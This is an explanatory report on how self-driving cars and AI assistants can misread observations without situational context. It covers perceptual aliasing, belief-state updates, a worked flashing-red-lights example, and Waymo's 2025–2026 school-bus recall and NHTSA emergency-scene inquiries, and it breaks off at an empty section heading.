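# Situational context and misread observations in self-driving cars and AI assistants

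## Observations, situations and context

Self-driving cars and AI assistants act on partial information about the world. A car's computer receives camera images and laser and radar returns, while an assistant such as a chatbot receives typed words, pictures and web pages. The same input can call for different actions in different circumstances, so a system may register it correctly and still do the wrong thing. Situational context is the information, beyond the input itself, that helps tell these circumstances apart. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from research on driving and older work on mobile computing, and it applies to assistants with little change.

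Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, give a pair of road scenes that isolates the problem. In both, the car's sensors find a stretch of road with nothing on it, and the software marks that stretch as free space. One is a street with a school on the right and a school bus waiting on the left, at the hour when classes have just ended. Children may cross between the parked cars, so even the legal speed limit may be too fast, and the free space is "not unconditionally drivable". The other is a motorway with a traffic jam in the right-hand lane, where the traffic rules allow the car to use the free space without further conditions. (The caption under the pictures assigns the caution to the motorway instead, evidently a slip, since the whole argument turns on the children.)

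"Unconditionally" is a strong word for a lane beside a queue, because an impatient driver can pull out of the queue, but the contrast still holds. The free space looks much the same from above in both pictures, so the difference has to come from the building, the bus and the time of day. Some of the context is not visible at all. Ullrich and colleagues point out that a weekday and a holiday would call for different driving on the school street, and a car can't get the school calendar from its cameras.

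### From scene to situation

An observation is whatever a system receives. A car's software uses its observations to build a description of its surroundings, which engineers call a scene. *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving* (Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues, 2015) defines a scene as a snapshot of the environment. It contains the fixed scenery (lanes, signs and kerbs, along with weather and light), the things that move or could move, the state and abilities of everyone present, including the car itself, and the relations among them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. According to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025), ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles, adopted both definitions. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) still treats them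 as standard.

A scene can be complete in a simulator, because the program that generates the world has access to all of it. On a real road the scene is "incomplete, incorrect, uncertain", as Ulbrich and colleagues put it. It also always reflects an observer's point of view, or several points of view when cars pool what they have sensed.

In the same paper, the situation is the whole set of circumstances that bear on the choice of behaviour at a given moment. Software derives it from the scene by selecting what matters and adding goals and values. In the paper's example, a cyclist on a separated bike lane is heading for a junction in the same direction as an automated car. If the car is going straight on and the cyclist cannot physically leave the lane, the software can omit the cyclist from the situation. If the car has to turn right, across the bike lane, the cyclist matters a great deal.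 The scene is identical in both cases, but the car's mission, which no sensor measures, is different. Other goals and values are permanent, such as the traffic law of the country the car is in, or the judgement that a child playing at the roadside deserves more attention than a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

Ulbrich and colleagues hold that a situation is always subjective, because it represents one participant's point of view. This makes error hard to define, since an observer can only get a situation wrong if there are facts to get wrong. Ulbrich and colleagues also discuss a distinction, due to Schmidt and co-workers, between the true situation facing an observer and the observer's subjective version of it, and they allow the true one only in a perfect simulation. That limit is fair for what a machine can represent, but the children on the pavement either intend to cross or do not,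 whatever any machine represents. This report therefore uses "situation" to mean the facts that decide what an observation means and what to do about it, including the rules in force, people's aims and what may happen next. The car or the assistant has only an account of those facts.

### Levels of awareness, and context

Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, described three levels of situation awareness in people: perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending their meaning, and projecting what comes next. Ullrich and colleagues apply the model to cars. On the school street, Level 1 means detecting the bus, the parked cars and the building, and registering the time and the weather. Level 2 means concluding from the school, the bus and the end of classes that children are on the move. Level 3 means forecasting that a child may step into the road in the next few seconds. This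 forecast can never be certain, because the goals of other road users are hidden.

Later levels can feed back into earlier ones. Once the software has inferred that children are likely, it can direct the perception system to the gaps between parked cars. But that inference was itself based on what the perception system reported, so an error in one can carry over to the other. Ullrich and colleagues see this as a problem for safety engineers, who like to secure each module separately by checking that the values it passes on are permissible. When modules depend on each other in a circle, the car can behave badly even if every value is permissible.

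Getting from Level 1 to Level 2 takes context. The standard definition in computing comes from Dey's *Understanding and Using Context* (2001), which defines context as any information that helps to characterise the situation of a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application. Dey applies this definition to an indoor electronic tour guide. He does not count the weather as context, because it does not affect an indoor tour, but he does count the presence of companions, because a visitor who comes with others may find different sites interesting. Earlier researchers had listed things that count as context, such as location and nearby people. Dey rejected these lists because what matters changes from one situation to the next. Even in his own example, the weather could become context, since heavy rain could well make a visitor want to stay inside longer.

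Dey's definition is broad enough to take in the observation itself. For the study of errors a narrower sense is handier, in which situational context is only what lies beyond the observation. Sohn, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for a Capability-driven Evaluation of Scenario Understanding*, set out what a driving system might draw on, using an existing scheme of six layers:

1. the road network and its regulations, such as markings and signs
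2. roadside structures
3. temporary changes, such as construction signs
4. moving objects, such as vehicles and pedestrians
5. time of day and weather
6. environmental factors and digital messages

They also add shared rules and values, and the driver, who may ask questions or give instructions. The school street involves several layers. The school is a roadside structure, the bus belongs with the vehicles, and the hour belongs with the weather. The holiday calendar doesn't clearly belong to any layer, unless the car receives it as a digital message.

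### Inside an automated driving system

Most of the industry uses the vocabulary published by the engineering society SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and choosing manoeuvres, but not deciding where to go. The term covers the top three of SAE's six levels of automation, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over, while at Levels 4 and 5 the system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop without one.

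A typical ADS works as a chain. Perception software combines camera, radar and laser data into a model of the surroundings, including the free space. Prediction software estimates where other road users will go. Planning software chooses a path and a speed, and control software turns the path into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. Perception corresponds to Endsley's Level 1 and prediction to Level 3. Level 2 has no module of its own. Ullrich and colleagues describe situation awareness as the link between perception and planning, spread over several modules and less settled than either sensing or following a planned path. Some designs replace the chain with one large network trained to do everything, and without separate modules it is even harder to check how the system arrived at its model of the road.

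An ADS below Level 5 also has an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, hours and other conditions in which its makers designed it to operate. One example in SAE International's document is a vehicle that may drive only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. In June 2026 a UN vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A draft of the rules, described in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), requires manufacturers to state an ODD's geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and the other road users it allows for.

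People in the industry sometimes confuse an ODD with context. For *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people who work on automated driving, most of them at suppliers and carmakers. None was entirely sure what a "context definition" described. Two thought it was the same thing as the ODD, while most saw the ODD as one way of representing the context. The majority view seems right. An ODD specifies where and when a car may drive itself, but not how the software should interpret a particular observation there, as the school street example shows. A car whose ODD covers both city streets and motorways would be within it in both of the road scenes described at the start.

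### Misreading and other failures

When a driverless car cannot handle a situation, it can call for remote assistance. SAE International defines this as information or advice from a person elsewhere, while the automated driving system continues to do all the driving. Steering or braking the car from a distance is classed separately, as remote driving. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the robotaxi company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven operators in the United States that month, says the work includes giving approvals and clarifications when a road situation is difficult or confusing.

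In one case in the SAE document, a car stops because it detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Nothing had broken, and the software had registered the object but mistaken it for an obstacle. This is a misreading, in which a system registers an observation but acts on the wrong account of the situation.

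To a bystander, other failures can look the same as a misread observation. In a missed detection, the software reports an empty road even though a child stands in plain view of the camera, so there is no observation to misread. In a sensor failure, the equipment has broken. SAE International gives the example of a radar fault that keeps a Level 3 system from detecting objects reliably, so the car slows down and alerts the person on board to take over. Planning can also fail after the software has interpreted the situation correctly. For example, it correctly predicts that a cyclist will ride straight across the junction but still computes a right turn that leaves too little room.

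Missing and misreading are harder to separate than these examples suggest. Ulbrich and colleagues remarked in 2015 that the technical systems of the day might be unable to tell a statue from a pedestrian standing still. If the software classifies a motionless pedestrian as scenery, it has registered a solid object of the right size in the right place, so by the definition this is a misreading. An engineer counting detected pedestrians would record it as a miss. The distinction matters mostly because the two errors may need different repairs. A sharper camera may help with the child the software failed to register, but it won't help with the holiday calendar.

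### What an assistant has to go on

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to give useful answers. A vision-language model takes images as well as text. Many assistants also have a memory, usually notes from earlier conversations that the software feeds back to the model. Developers call an assistant an agent when it has tools, such as a browser or access to a mailbox, that let it act as well as answer. Self-driving cars and AI assistants have begun to overlap. Sohn and colleagues, who study the use of such models in cars, list camera images, maps, the driver's spoken instructions and a memory of past observations and actions among the inputs.

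Developers use the word "context" differently, which can cause confusion. They use it for everything the model has to work with at one moment, and they call the limit on that amount the context window. Much of that material is observation. It always includes the user's message but often leaves out the user's reason for sending it.

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the old drafts in a shared folder. The observation is that sentence and a list of files with their dates. The situation includes which drafts the user has in mind, whether a colleague still works from one of them, and whether anyone has kept a backup. The agent could read every file name and date correctly and still delete the colleague's draft. Endsley's levels fit the case well enough, with the words and dates at the first level, what the user wants at the second, and the deletion's effect on other people at the third.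 Heyn and colleagues quote a definition of context by Chen and co-workers that includes people's "situational roles, beliefs, and intentions". These are often most of the context an assistant needs, while a car also needs many other kinds.

A self-driving car cannot observe whether a child is about to run into the road, and an AI assistant cannot observe what its user wants. Each has to infer the hidden fact from evidence that fits more than one answer, and then act. Stopping in the road and declining to answer are also actions. Engineers often represent the result of this inference as a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible situation. Some systems add a world model, a learned model that predicts how the situation will develop and respond to the system's actions. The car is moving and may have a second or less to act, while the assistant can usually wait and can often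 ask the person who knows the answer.

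## Why one observation can call for opposite actions

The school street and the motorway gave a car's software the same free space but called for different driving. Machine-learning researchers call this perceptual aliasing, meaning that one observation or internal representation stands for two or more situations. *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) introduced the term for programs that learn by reinforcement, or trial and error guided by numerical rewards. The paper's program attended to only a couple of objects at a time to keep the task manageable, so two different piles of blocks could produce the same internal state.

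Chrisman's *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (1992) gives a simpler example. A robot sees only what is in front of it, but whether it should back up depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it. Robotics researchers still use the term "perceptual aliasing". *UniMem* (2026) applies it to robot arms that receive nearly identical images at two steps of a task but need to move differently, depending on what they have already done.

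Whitehead and Ballard write that aliasing can be "a blessing or a curse". A car that ignores the colour of parked cars merges a huge number of situations without harm. Merging causes problems when the situations need different actions, and in reinforcement learning it can cause problems even when they need the same one. Whitehead and Ballard describe a row of eight positions with a reward at the far end, where the third and sixth positions produce the same internal state. Moving right is best in both. But the program rates each internal state by averaging past results, so the merged state gets a rating between the two positions' true values of 2,048 and 4,000. That rating is too high for the third position, so from the fourth, stepping back looks better than going on. The program then drifts away from the correct behaviour even if it started with it.

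### Acting on the current observation alone

A policy is a rule that picks an action for each input. If the only input is the current observation, the policy must pick the same action every time that observation occurs. If one situation that produces the observation requires the car to stay put and another requires it to move, any action the policy picks will be wrong in one of them. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) shows that a policy can guarantee a valid action if and only if, for every observation, all the situations that could have produced it share at least one valid action. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. If k situations produce the same observation and no two of them share a valid action, the worst-case chance of success is at most 1/k.

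Heng tested this on a leading language model with 40 tasks in which three teams commit, revert and re-apply changes to one shared setting, and the model has to name the version now in force. When the model could see the whole log, it got all 40 right. When the last event was hidden, three histories fitted the same log, and the model scored between 12 and 17, where guessing would get about 13. More reasoning, reviewer roles and majority votes did not raise the score significantly above chance, but adding one sentence that stated the missing event raised it back to 40. Heng designed the tasks so that, with the last event hidden, nothing the model could see would settle the answer. The experiment therefore supports the theorem but doesn't measure how often real tasks are like this.

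The condition also shows when aliasing is harmless. If slowing down is acceptable in both situations, a car that can't tell them apart can slow down. Much cautious driving relies on this, but stopping isn't always acceptable, because the stopped car may be blocking an ambulance.

When no shared action exists, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan prove this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994) with a world of two places that look identical but require different actions. The right action earns a reward R and moves the learner to the other place, while the wrong action loses R and leaves it where it is. Suppose R is 1 and each step's reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the previous step's. Always acting correctly is then worth 10. The best fixed response is right once and wrong for ever after, which comes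 to −8, and choosing by coin toss each time averages 0. These gaps grow in proportion to R. Alternating the two actions, however, is worth at least 8, because only the first step can go wrong. To alternate, the learner has to remember its last action, which the current observation does not contain.

### Keeping a belief state

The standard way to use such memory is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought into AI from operations research. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a set of possible observations, a reward for each action in each state, and two tables of probabilities, T and O. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The system cannot see the state, so it keeps a belief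 state, b, and updates it after every action and observation:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

- $s$ is a state the world may have been in, and $b(s)$ is the probability the system gave it.
- $a$ is the action the system has just taken, and $o$ is the observation that followed.
- $s'$ is a state the world may be in now, and $b'(s')$ is its new probability.
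- $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability that action $a$ turns state $s$ into $s'$. Adding up over every $s$ gives the probability of $s'$ before the observation comes in.
- $O(s', a, o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ if action $a$ has led to $s'$.
- $\Pr(o \mid a, b)$ is the overall probability of that observation. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A robot starts on one of those three, with equal probability, and tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. After one attempt without reaching the goal, the probabilities for the three plain squares, from west to east, are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot is probably on the easternmost square, even though every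 square it has observed looked the same.

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, given a correct belief state, no further detail about the past would improve the decision. This depends on T and O being right, and nobody has the true tables for a real road. Driving still fits the general form, because drivers' intentions and whatever is behind a parked van are hidden states. *Vec-QMDP* (2026), a planner for self-driving cars, keeps a belief over the paths other road users may take and compares nine manoeuvres over the next eight seconds. Other designs, such as the one in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), learn a compact summary of the past instead of using explicit probabilities. Because no one can list every possible situation in advance, *DriveMind* (2026) keeps several weighted descriptions of the scene in ordinary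 language. A system that keeps only the most likely description loses the weights, which should sometimes decide the action.

### A worked example: flashing red lights

Suppose a car's camera registers flashing red lights, but the vehicle carrying them is hard to make out. It is either a school bus loading children, so the car must stay where it is, or an emergency vehicle that needs room, so the car should move. (Robotaxis have had real trouble with school buses, which the next section covers.) Moving when the vehicle is a bus carries a penalty of 1000, staying when it is an emergency vehicle carries a penalty of 100, and the right action carries no penalty.

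Let p be the probability of a bus. Staying then has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − p), and moving has an expected loss of 1000 × p. The two are equal when p is 100/1100, or about 0.09, and the car should stay if p is higher. If there is an 85 per cent chance that the lights belong to an emergency vehicle, p is 0.15, so the car should stay even though a bus is the less likely situation.

Now add the time of day. On a school morning most such lights are on buses, and late at night hardly any are.

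| Time | Probability of a bus | Expected cost of staying | Expected cost of moving | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School morning | 0.90 | 10 | 900 | Stay |
| Late at night | 0.02 | 98 | 20 | Move |
| Unknown, both equally common | 0.46 | 54 | 460 | Stay |

The camera image is the same in every row. Without a clock, the car does best by always staying, with an average loss of 54 per encounter. With a clock, it stays in the morning and moves at night, which reduces the average loss by 39, to 15.

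All of that 39 comes from the late-night cases, since the car would have stayed in the morning anyway. Context has value only when it can change the action. If buses made up 20 per cent of the late-night lights, the car should stay at both times, so the clock would be worth nothing even though it still moved the probability from 0.9 to 0.2.

The same arithmetic can be used to decide when the car should ask for help. Kaelbling and colleagues note that information is worth getting only when its benefit exceeds the loss from getting it. A remote assistant who could always identify the vehicle would reduce the car's expected loss by 10 on a school morning and 20 late at night, so the car should ask if the delay would cause a smaller loss than that. Sometimes the car can get information by moving. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*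 (2026) describes a car that chooses its actions partly to reveal what another driver intends.

Even the choice that is best on average sometimes endangers children. Late at night, one set of lights in fifty belongs to a bus, perhaps back from a school trip, and the car moves off while children are getting on or off. The car misreads these lights even though it has used its context correctly. Whether that is acceptable depends on the penalties assigned to each error, and people could dispute whether endangering children should count as ten times worse than delaying an ambulance. If the penalty for wrongly moving were 10,000, the threshold for staying would drop to about 0.01. The car should then stay at night as well, and knowing the time would again make no difference to its decision.

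### Noise and ambiguity

Another camera frame would not have provided the information that the clock did. *Perseus* (2011), which presents a method for solving POMDPs, gives two reasons why an observation may fail to identify the state. One state can produce different readings, which is noise, or several states can produce the same reading, which is ambiguity.

Repeated observations can compensate for noise. In Kaelbling and colleagues' best-known example, a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door brings a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and gives the correct side 85 per cent of the time. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until one side has come up two more times than the other. If listening is right only 65 per cent of the time, the difference has to be five. At 50 per cent, the sound would be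 equally likely wherever the tiger was, so no amount of listening would help.

The belief update explains this, because an observation changes the odds between two states only by the ratio of their O values. If a bus and an emergency vehicle are equally likely to produce the image, that ratio is 1, and a hundred more frames leave the odds unchanged. They only make it more certain that the lights are red and flashing, which was never in doubt. Hearing a siren would change the odds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the car's microphone picks one up in 80 per cent of the emergency cases and 5 per cent of the bus cases. On a school morning, a siren would then cut the probability of a bus from 0.9 to 0.36, which is a big change, but the car should still stay.

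Training data raise the same problem. Whether more data can reduce an uncertainty depends on where the data come from, as Young (2026) shows in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Textbooks usually leave this out when they divide uncertainty into an epistemic part, which more data can remove, and an aleatoric part, which nothing can. In Young's construction, a hidden coin decides the answer in one region, but all the training examples come from another region, where the answers have nothing to do with the coin. However many of those examples there are, predictions in the first region stay at fifty-fifty, while a single example from that region settles the answer. Similarly, a carmaker that records flashing lights only on school mornings may learn very little about flashing lights at midnight, however many mornings it records.

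Young also finds a flaw in a common measure of uncertainty, the disagreement among separately trained networks. Under some kinds of training, this disagreement falls to zero while the real uncertainty is unchanged, so agreement among the networks is weak evidence that a scene is unambiguous.

More facts about each case usually help where more cases do not. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the confidence of classifiers, gives the example of a property that looks almost certain not to sell. Adding the fact that it is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the predicted chance of a sale closer to even, which rightly makes the prediction less certain.

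### When the difference is in the picture

A fair objection is that two real scenes never match pixel for pixel. School buses are long and, in the United States, yellow, and ambulances carry markings. On this view, exact aliasing occurs only in toy worlds of identical squares, and a good enough camera would solve the problem.

Aliasing can occur even when the images differ. *Robust Active Perception via Data-association aware Belief Space planning* (2016) distinguishes exact aliasing, in which two scenes can produce the same noise-free observation, from probabilistic aliasing, in which an observation is almost equally probable under both. Two views of flashing lights through rain and glare will differ in thousands of pixels. If those differences are as likely with a bus as with an ambulance, they don't change the odds of one versus the other.

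The objection also assumes that the part of the system that chooses the action works directly from the pixels. In a typical driving system, planning software receives a list of objects and free areas, and in a vision-language model an image encoder first turns the picture into a list of numbers. Whitehead and Ballard's definition concerns this internal state, which can lack details that the camera captured.

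*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) demonstrates such losses in CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures paired with text. The paper describes a search through large image collections for pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically but a second encoder, trained on images alone, does not. Each pair had to have a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in the second encoder, where 1 is a perfect match. The search found pairs with obvious visual differences. Later parts of a model could in principle use the small difference that remains between CLIP's encodings, but they would have to learn to detect it.

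Sometimes the encoder keeps the detail but the rest of the model fails to use it. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports tests with simple drawings, such as pairs of circles and crossing lines. A basic classifier could solve two of the tasks from the encoders' output with at least 99.47 per cent accuracy, so the output contained the necessary information, yet the complete models failed at such drawings. One explanation, from *VLMs Need Words* (2026), is that models compare things much better when they can name them. Models performed substantially better on familiar, nameable objects and faces than on unfamiliar ones, even where the internal representation held what the task required. Training directly on the task reduced the dependence on names, but such training works only if the encoder's output still contains the detail.

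Designers can also search for lost distinctions before a system encounters them. Heng describes a loop that looks for two situations that look the same in the chosen inputs but allow different actions, adds the lowest-cost input that separates them, and repeats until it finds no more pairs. In a test on projects whose rules changed two or three times, the loop kept the inputs sufficient at 28 per cent of the cost of sharing everything. However, it needs a list of possible situations to search, and it cannot find a fact that nobody put in the model.

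## Road signals that depend on rules and authority

The meaning of a signal on a public road often depends on a rule or on who is giving the signal. In the United States, flashing red lights on a school bus require drivers to stop and wait, those on a fire engine require them to make way, and those on a traffic light require them to stop but let them go once the way is clear. Cones close a lane when they are set out in a line, but not when they are stacked on a lorry. A raised palm is an order if it comes from a police officer directing traffic, but a pedestrian may only be saying thank you.

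The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Its letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), defines a traffic control device as anything that uses colours, shapes, words or sounds mainly to give road users a rule, a warning or guidance. The definition includes the signs and lights on a school bus. A camera can record a device's colour or shape but not its purpose, so the software has to infer the purpose from the setting.

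Signals can also contradict each other. An officer may wave cars through a red light or hold them at a green one, and drivers must follow the officer. A car can therefore recognise every signal in view and still misjudge which are in force or which takes precedence.

### The school-bus recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right side of a stopped school bus. The bus's red lights were flashing. Its driver had put out the stop arm, a sign on the left of the bus, and the crossing arm, a bar at the front that keeps children out of the driver's blind spot. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car first stopped. It then steered right to clear the corner of the bus, turned left in front of it, near students who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm.

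NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after video of the incident had reached the news. It had only this one case on file, but it thought earlier ones very likely, because Waymo's cars were by then covering about two million miles a week. (That mileage is also one reason why Waymo features in so many of the public cases.)

The video doesn't show whether the car's software missed the lights and the stop arm or registered them and drew the wrong conclusion. Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December. With the recall, Waymo formally declared a safety defect in the software of 3,067 cars. None had to go to a garage, because Waymo owns them all and had already installed a corrected version.

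According to the filing, Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", a group that includes public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could determine that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and should move off. This feature already existed, but the problem began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions and reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

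So the cars had detected the bus and had stopped or begun to stop for it. They misjudged whether the bus was waiting for them to move. A bus trying to pull out may need a car to make room, but a bus loading children is not trying to go anywhere. In the previous section's worked example, the car couldn't tell whether the red lights belonged to a bus or an emergency vehicle, and knowing which it was would have been enough to decide what to do. Here, identifying the school bus was not enough, because a car may have to either make room for it or stay stopped.

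Waymo does not explain in the filing how the new prediction method led to the error. The software may plausibly have wrongly predicted that the bus was about to move, which would make a car standing near it look like an obstruction. The change to prediction exposed a fault in an existing feature, and Ullrich and colleagues worry about this sort of dependence between modules.

This account of the cause comes only from the manufacturer, Waymo, but the company holds the cars' records and made the statement in a legally required filing. It is less certain that the filing covers the car in the Atlanta video. The first event in Waymo's chronology has the same date, 22 September, and may well involve the same car, but the filing does not name a city and the details differ. Waymo reports that its car slowed to 5 mph before going on, and that it found the event through its own monitoring. NHTSA describes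 the Atlanta car as stopping and learned of it from the media.

The corrected software no longer prioritizes keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo rolled it out gradually between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and no collisions.

Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, had been keeping its own count. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office to Waymo on 24 November, refers to 19 documented incidents there. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were traveling to and from school, and Topka asked whether it had done so. In one incident, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, a car passed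 the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district also told NHTSA of five incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The rollout took almost two weeks, so some of the cars in those five incidents may still have been running the old version. The five incidents are therefore weaker evidence against the fix than later ones, which the old version can't explain.

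### A wrong answer in Austin

By 12 January 2026, all the affected cars had been running the corrected software for eight weeks. At about 7:55 that morning, in clear weather and daylight, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, used video to reconstruct what happened next and published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

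An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle overtook the waiting car and passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind the Waymo did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

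The car's software had evidently registered a possible school bus, and the question concerned the hidden fact that should have decided the car's action. It is on record that a human assistant wrongly answered "No", but the reason is not, and the NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause. Four vehicles had driven past the bus by the time the assistant answered. An observer would expect traffic to flow past a bus if its signals were off, so this may have misled the assistant, though that is a guess.

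Whether drivers must stop also depends on the layout of the road. Texas law exempts them if the bus is on a separate carriageway. East Oltorf Street has five lanes but no physical divider between the two directions, so the exemption didn't apply to the Waymo car or the other drivers that morning. Some of those drivers may have thought it did, and others may have ignored the bus. A raised strip down the middle of the street would have made three of the six passes legal, even with the same lights and stop arms.

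Asking was reasonable by the previous section's arithmetic, which assumed an assistant who was always right. If assistants sometimes make mistakes, the software should treat an answer as one more observation and update its probabilities. Suppose the probability of active signals is 0.95 based on the camera images, and assistants answer correctly 95 per cent of the time (both figures are invented). A "No" then reduces the probability only to 0.5. With the penalties used earlier, the car should stay put because this is above the threshold of about 0.09. A "No" would justify moving off only if assistants got fewer than about one answer in 190 wrong.

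A car that followed this rule could ask again, or wait until the stop arms came in. Waiting behind a bus causes only a small delay, which usually ends by itself. The NTSB has not described how much weight Waymo's software gives to an assistant's answer, or whether it compares the answer with what the cameras still detect.

NHTSA had asked about this almost six weeks earlier, in its information request of 3 December. It asked what role remote assistance played around school buses, what criteria the software or an assistant used to decide that a car could proceed, and whether Waymo's approach varied by location. The request covered cars that pass a bus as its stop arm begins to extend or as loading ends, so a car's duty could change while it was waiting.

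### Incidents after the fix

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has solved the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, lists 19 violations from the Austin district and six from Atlanta public schools.

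Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA has kept the total confidential. Without the total, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it. The corrected software had been on the road for almost a year when the query opened, including most of two school terms and part of a third. Even if the fix had halved the number of incidents per school week, most incidents would still have come after it. NHTSA's finding therefore shows that the incidents continued, but not that the fix had no effect.

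Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March". This is compatible with NHTSA's findings, since the later incidents could have been concentrated between November and March. Waymo could also have had incidents without receiving citations, as happened with the earliest event in its own recall filing. Schools also close for much of the summer, so there are few buses to pass then.

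The causes of the later incidents have not been established, and the query is partly meant to find them. They may differ from the cause that Waymo described in December 2025. In the Austin case, the car waited and then acted on a wrong answer, and changing the ranking of priorities would not have prevented that.

### Police stops and emergency scenes

Police officers can close a piece of road without a barrier. Their cars, lights and positions mark it as off limits, even if the traffic light is green and there is room to drive through. In late 2025 a Waymo car in Los Angeles drove through an active police stop. Outside observers cannot tell whether the software failed to recognise the police activity or recognised it and still classified the path as permissible.

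Over the following months NHTSA came to see such incidents as a pattern. On 8 July 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless systems that driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). The agency told developers to make the problem a priority and said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

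Morrison did not name a company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* describes Waymo as the obvious target. It adds that NHTSA often opens formal safety investigations into similar concerns but had not opened one into this issue. Waymo declined to comment.

The letter describes both missed detections and misreadings as an inability to "detect and appropriately respond". NHTSA gives no dates, places or technical findings for the incidents behind the letter, so readers cannot tell how many were of each kind.

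Morrison called the inability a functional insufficiency, an engineering term for a hazard caused by shortcomings in a system's design or performance rather than by a broken part. He also denied that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", a dispute covered in a later section.

The errors on NHTSA's list include failing to move out of an ambulance's way and driving into an emergency scene. Making cars more hesitant whenever they detect flashing lights would probably reduce the intrusions but increase the blockages. Making them quicker to clear the way can also cause errors. In the incidents behind the school-bus recall, Waymo's cars passed loading buses because of a feature meant to keep them from obstructing other vehicles.

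A better rule would depend on where the emergency vehicle is and what it is doing. An ambulance may flash its lights in the same way whether it is approaching from behind and needs the lane or is parked beside a crash where people may be kneeling on the road. A car can distinguish most such cases by the ambulance's speed and position, but a car that has just made way for a moving ambulance may need to stay well back once the ambulance stops.

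### Closed freeway lanes

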